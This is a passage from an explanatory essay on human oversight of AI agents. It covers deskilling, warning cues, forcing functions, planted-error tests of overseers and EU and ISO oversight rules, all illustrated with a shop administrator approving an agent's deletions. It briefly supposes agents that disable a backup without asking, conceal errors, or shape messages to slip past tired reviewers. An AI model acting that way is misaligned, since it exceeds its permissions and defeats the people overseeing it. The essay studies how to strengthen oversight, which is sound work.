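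If this holds for agents, the kind of help matters as well as the amount. A request that reads "remove confirmed duplicates" gives the administrator a direct answer, whereas a request to decide which of three doubtful pairs of records are duplicates would make them use their judgement. Spatola's summary does not include sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how much it matters. It also does not establish whether people had lost skill or merely stopped checking.

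#### People who are still learning

People can also lack a skill because they never acquired it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI use can cause this in a randomised experiment with 52 software developers. The developers had to complete programming tasks using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

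Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work, which is much of what an overseer of a coding agent has to do. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

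Developers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so this is stronger evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study. But the experiment covered only one session with a chat assistant, followed immediately by the quiz. It cannot show whether developers would catch up over months of work, or how well either group would have spotted an agent's mistakes. An agent that completes the whole task could leave a person with even less to learn from, but this is an inference that Shen and Tamkin did not test.

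Training new administrators may be a bigger problem for employers than keeping experienced ones in practice. An experienced administrator whose skills have faded can recover some of them with a refresher course, but a new one would have to learn the job from the beginning in a workplace where nobody does it by hand any more.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects on people's thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as users get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, companies that redesign work around today's findings may be designing for a temporary problem.

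Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, experience with search engines is a poor guide to using agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Second, reports of fading attention and weaker thinking are already appearing. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

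The comparison with search engines seems weak for the reason they give, but their evidence of harm is weaker than they suggest. It consists of users' own accounts and a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. That could mean the chatbot made the task easier, and it does not show that those people would miss more errors when supervising an agent.

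The speed at which models change is a better argument, because what the administrator has learned about the agent's mistakes may be useless once the provider replaces the underlying model. But new models could also help the administrator, if each makes fewer serious mistakes than the last.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt. Developers plan more carefully with agents before letting them start, and experienced users choose when to interrupt. Researchers at Stanford University analysed conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 and found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them, usually adapting what Claude produced before using it. Anthropic, which gave the researchers access to the data, adds that people varied in how much of the output they understood. Someone can direct the work confidently without being able to tell whether the result is right.

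To adapt well, people also need to find out about their mistakes. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment who had not practised with failures apparently learned from the first one they met. The administrator with 240 requests a day will never hear about most of the harmful deletions they approve, so they may well adapt to an agent that appears to fail once every three weeks.

Experience with an agent also cannot replace practice at the task it has taken over. A user may become very good at writing instructions and choosing when to interrupt, while slowly forgetting how to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest, among other remedies, that overseers regularly do the task without AI, much as pilots have to keep flying. In the shop, the administrator would merge some of the duplicates by hand, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

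## Can better design and testing of oversight do what training does not?

A better approval screen can help an overseer catch more errors without teaching them anything. In experiments with decision aids, some designs have reduced how often people accept wrong advice, though none has eliminated the problem. Very few of these experiments have involved overseers of agents. An employer can use testing to measure how many errors a particular overseer catches with a particular system.

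### A warning light for bad advice

In June 2026 Qazi and colleagues posted a preprint on a trial of warning cues. Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was the average of three LLMs' ratings of the recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. In the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues specified that the light would be red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

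Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. The score covers all six cases, so the cues may have helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice, or both. It is also unclear which cues helped, because no physician saw only one.

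The gain does not show that the physicians became more competent. A physician who sees a red light might reread the case and use their own judgement where it is most needed, or might simply pick another diagnosis, deferring to three models instead of one. Either response could raise their score. To tell the two apart, researchers could make the light wrong in some cases, or take it away and see whether the physicians still noticed errors. The registered plan includes neither test. The cues look more like a second machine's judgement delivered at a useful moment than like training, since nothing in them would have taught physicians to recognise a mistake unaided.

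That can still be useful if the second machine is right when the first is wrong, but a green light on a wrong diagnosis would give the physician another reason to accept it. The registration lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the three planned raters, and GPT-5.1 is ChatGPT's own model. Researchers inserted the errors it rated in the trial, but in a hospital it would be rating its own mistakes, which it is probably less likely to detect. Other companies' models may share some of those mistakes.

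Suppose the shop adds such a light to its agent's deletion requests. The administrator used to catch half of the harmful requests. The light flags 80 percent of them, and the administrator, who now opens the log only when the light is red, catches 90 percent of those flagged. The overall catch rate rises from 50 to 72 percent. But the catch rate for harmful requests that the light misses falls from 50 percent to zero, and these may be the hardest for any machine to find.

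### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment that analyzed data from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers, and its suggestions were right 75 percent of the time.

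Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| Share of participants' choices of which ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
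| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw its suggestions still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the ordinary design. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right slightly less often, about 67 percent of the time compared with 72 percent for the ordinary design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing people to think but doesn't show that having them decide first works better than the other two methods.

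Deciding first takes time, although Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how much. Even a 30-second wait would add two hours to the administrator's day if it applied to all 240 requests. Making a full decision before every request would mean doing the agent's work, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. In a quicker version, the administrator would enter the number of records they expect to lose, and the screen would then show the agent's number. To answer, they would have to open the log and find the 900 duplicates, so the request for 1,312 would contradict the number they had just entered. The shop could reserve this step for irreversible deletions.

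The experiment gives limited support to these designs' reputation for being unpopular, and to Mitchell and colleagues' warning that users may prefer systems that let them over-rely. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them frequently (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference was not statistically significant. However, people who liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A provider that picks the approval screen with the best customer survey scores may therefore pick one that makes people careless.

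Explanations, a more popular remedy, may not help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and members of the public judging tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion were wrong more often than people who did not, whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasoning or highlighted text. Written reasoning made over-reliance worse. Tutors followed a wrong bare label in 66 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the public, so their expertise gave them only modest protection.

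However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found in a radiology experiment that physicians' accuracy depended heavily on how an LLM presented its advice. Neither the LLM's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy significantly compared with having no AI.

### People who decide first and still defer

Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the person has some basis for that decision. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which all participants recorded their own view before hearing from an AI. They knew little about the subjects, which were law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. The researchers told participants that it was usually but not always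 right.

In the first study, 192 online workers answered four questions each and then discussed them with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, but the chatbot alone would have scored 75 percent. Half of them had first read arguments from the chatbot for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Telling people about a possible bonus made no difference.

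The successful conversations show what a capable overseer might do. In 72 cases, a participant got the right answer although the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it from several angles. These methods would work less well against a system that is wrong but consistent, or one that conceals its errors.

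The second study gave people far better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. The list did not help. Accuracy was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without. Experts had judged that only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a layperson.

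Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants who found that one claim in the answer was true may have taken this as evidence that the whole answer was correct. The pattern was the same in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

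Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they scored 73 percent on average. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the range suggests that who the overseer is could matter more than which procedure they follow.

The results probably differ from those of the meal experiment because people there knew more about the task. Without help, they could find the right ingredient among about ten nearly half the time, so their first answers were worth considering. In the confirmation bias studies, people's first answers were little better than chance, so they had no good reason to stick to them. Design can only bring out domain skill that an overseer already has. The second study also shows why telling the administrator to "look into it" may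 not be enough, because they may find plenty of real duplicates in the log and approve the deletion with more confidence than before.

### An inventory of measures

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and employers could use to keep overseers effective. They drew the list from research on automation and human-computer interaction and did not test the measures themselves. The table applies the main types to the shop.

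| Type of measure | What the shop could do | Known evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Make the administrator enter an expected number of deletions, or name the assumption behind an approval | A few studies, which found that friction can change how much people rely on an agent |
| Fewer and grouped approvals | Let the agent read data freely, and show related deletions together as one set of changes | Providers and developers already do this; little evidence on catch rates |
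| Monitoring of reviewers | Track review times and rejections, and plant errors | Anthropic's planted command measured vigilance, but did not test how to improve it |
| Breaks and rotation | Limit sessions and swap overseers | Indirect: testers refused the planted command less often after many requests |
| Practice without AI | Have the administrator merge some duplicates by hand | None known |
| Role design | Choose someone who knows the database, and drop targets for requests cleared | None known |

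*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which extra friction or selective delegation during multi-step agent tasks influenced people's reliance. Influencing reliance may not help people catch errors, because an overseer who relies less may also reject more good work. Researchers have also started to apply forcing functions to whole plans, which are closer to what an agent's overseer reviews. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this approach in AI-assisted writing.

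Reducing the number of approvals is the measure most likely to save time. If only 20 of the shop's 240 daily requests could do lasting damage, the administrator could spend three minutes on each of those and finish in an hour. But somebody has to decide in advance which requests are harmless, and the agent that switched off the backup did so without asking. Grouping requests by task lets the administrator notice that a task would delete too many records, which no single request would reveal. But the administrator may also skim a list of 1,312 records and approve it with one click.

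Monitoring relies on signs that a reviewer's attention is fading, such as review times that drop while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who stops opening the log even for risky requests. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could reveal the training loop they fear.

Role design includes separating the power to approve an action from any interest in its approval. If the shop's marketing manager wants a clean mailing list by Friday, someone else should approve the deletions. Like breaks, rotation and planted errors, this separation does not depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues expect such measures to keep working as the overseer's judgement declines, but recommend combining several because they doubt that any one is enough.

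### Planted errors

Most of these measures are meant to improve oversight but don't show whether it works. An employer can test this directly by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments, and recording which ones the overseer catches.

Airport security has done this for more than two decades. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message saying that the threat was artificial or, if they let the bag through, what they missed. The airport can measure each screener's catch rate under normal working conditions, and screeners get practice with threats they might otherwise never see.

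The shop could do the same by occasionally changing an approval request so that it deletes too many records. If the administrator approved it, the software would have to block the deletion and tell them immediately, so that they learn they can miss bad requests. The planted errors should also include problems that the agent does not mention, such as the disabled backup, or the shop would learn nothing about omission errors.

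Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest using them on agents too. A company could delete a file, ask an agent to summarise it, and check whether the agent reports that the file is missing.

### How many planted errors are enough

If an overseer's true catch rate is *r*, and the planted errors are equally hard and independent, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *r* to the power of *n*. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors has a 4.4 percent chance of catching 14 in a row, so a run of 14 rules out a catch rate of 80 percent or less at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose 1 percent of the administrator's 240 daily requests, or 2.4 a day, are planted errors.

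| Catch rate to rule out | Errors to catch without a miss | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 5 | about 2 |
| 80% or less | 14 | about 6 |
| 90% or less | 29 | about 12 |
| 95% or less | 59 | about 25 |

Showing that an administrator meets the highest standard takes more than a month of work. If the provider replaces the agent's model every month, the administrator could never finish the test on one version. The shop could get a result sooner by pooling several overseers. Five people with 240 requests each would meet 59 planted errors in five days, but the result would measure the team as a whole and could hide one member who misses most of the errors they see.

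A test that allows no misses will also fail many good overseers. An overseer who catches 95 percent of errors has only a 49 percent chance of catching 14 in a row. If the shop plants 22 errors and allows one miss, the test takes about nine days. It can still rule out a catch rate of 80 percent, and the same overseer's chance of passing rises to 70 percent.

Identifying a poor overseer is much quicker than certifying a good one. An overseer who catches 95 percent of errors would miss both of the first two planted errors only once in 400. One who caught 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss both about three times in four. One day of planted errors would therefore give the shop a strong hint that something was wrong.

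Planted errors also change the overseer's incentives, because the employer traces every one the overseer misses. In the earlier model of checking, the penalty had to equal about 35 working days of the overseer's time when one request in 500 was wrong and the employer traced only one missed error in ten. If another 1 percent of requests are planted errors, the penalty needed falls to about five and a half hours, so an awkward conversation and a day of retraining might be enough.

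### Surveillance, gaming and vigilance

Planting errors is a way of monitoring staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. An administrator who fears dismissal over a missed error may reject every unusual request. The shop could tell staff that it plants errors, limit who sees individual results, and respond to a miss first with a break or more practice. But if repeated misses never have consequences, the test cannot protect customers from an overseer who does not catch errors.

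Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would look for signs of declining oversight. But the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so an agent that scores overseers could itself be high-risk and need human oversight.

People can learn to do well on the test without getting better at the job. If every planted deletion involves a round number of records, the administrator will learn to look for round numbers. If the employer tracks how long reviews take, people can leave the log open without reading it. Employers can cheat as well, by planting obvious errors and reporting a high catch rate. The shop would need a varied supply of errors, ideally based on real failures, and somebody other than the administrator's manager to choose them.

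Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. In a 2005 laboratory study modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Planted errors would raise the share of bad requests from the shop's real rate of 0.2 percent to about 1.2 percent, which may keep the administrator more alert. The measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If the shop certifies its administrator in October and then stops planting errors, the administrator's catch rate will probably fall without anyone noticing.

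Some of the extra catches may come with more false alarms, because Wolfe's later work suggests that people who see targets more often become more willing to say that one is there. The shop should therefore count the good requests the administrator stops as well as the bad ones they approve, so that an administrator who rejects everything would fail the test. This fits the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

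In some jobs, errors can't be counted precisely because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an LLM's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A tester can easily plant a wrong count of duplicates, but planting an unfair rejection of a job applicant requires agreement on what is unfair. Employers will be tempted to test for the errors that are easiest to define, which may not be the ones that matter most.

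### A rule that requires demonstrated competence

A law could require proof of competence from anyone who approves an agent's irreversible actions. It might oblige the employer to show that:

- the overseer caught a set share of planted errors on the system they will oversee, with its real screen and log and at a normal workload;
- the errors included both wrong requests and problems that the system did not flag;
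- the overseer wrongly stopped no more than a set share of good requests;
- the employer repeated the test at fixed intervals and after any significant change to the system;
- an overseer who failed stopped approving such actions until they passed, and the agent lost permission to take them if nobody else qualified.

The EU already has rules of this kind for airport screeners, who must take regular image recognition tests and recertify periodically. Green's proposal would have agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, whereas this rule would also apply to each overseer and continue after adoption.

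The pass mark would have to depend on the possible harm. Catching 80 percent of an agent's errors may be enough if the agent deletes records that the shop can restore from a backup, but not if it sends payments. A small company could not run a 25-day test for every employee, so providers might have to supply tested sets of planted errors with their agents. A regulator would then need to check that the planted errors were not too easy to catch.

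When an overseer fails a test, the employer should find out why. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it, interpreting it and being able to act on it. More training would help mainly with interpretation, while the other failures call for a better log, a better screen, or a change in authority and workload. The rule should therefore require that overseers be tested on the job rather than in a classroom.

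Current standards require less. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to determine what competence its people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. If it uses training to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the training worked. This is more than Article 4 of the AI Act requires. But the standard does not prescribe a catch rate or planted errors, so a company could satisfy an auditor with diplomas and course evaluations. It is also voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding.

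The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on human oversight to support the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, if a provider follows such a standard once the EU has formally recognised it, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, including those of Article 14. The presumption does not extend to Article 26, which governs whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. Even a demanding standard could therefore require the maker of a hiring agent to test its oversight screen on typical users without establishing whether the recruiter using it at a given company catches errors.
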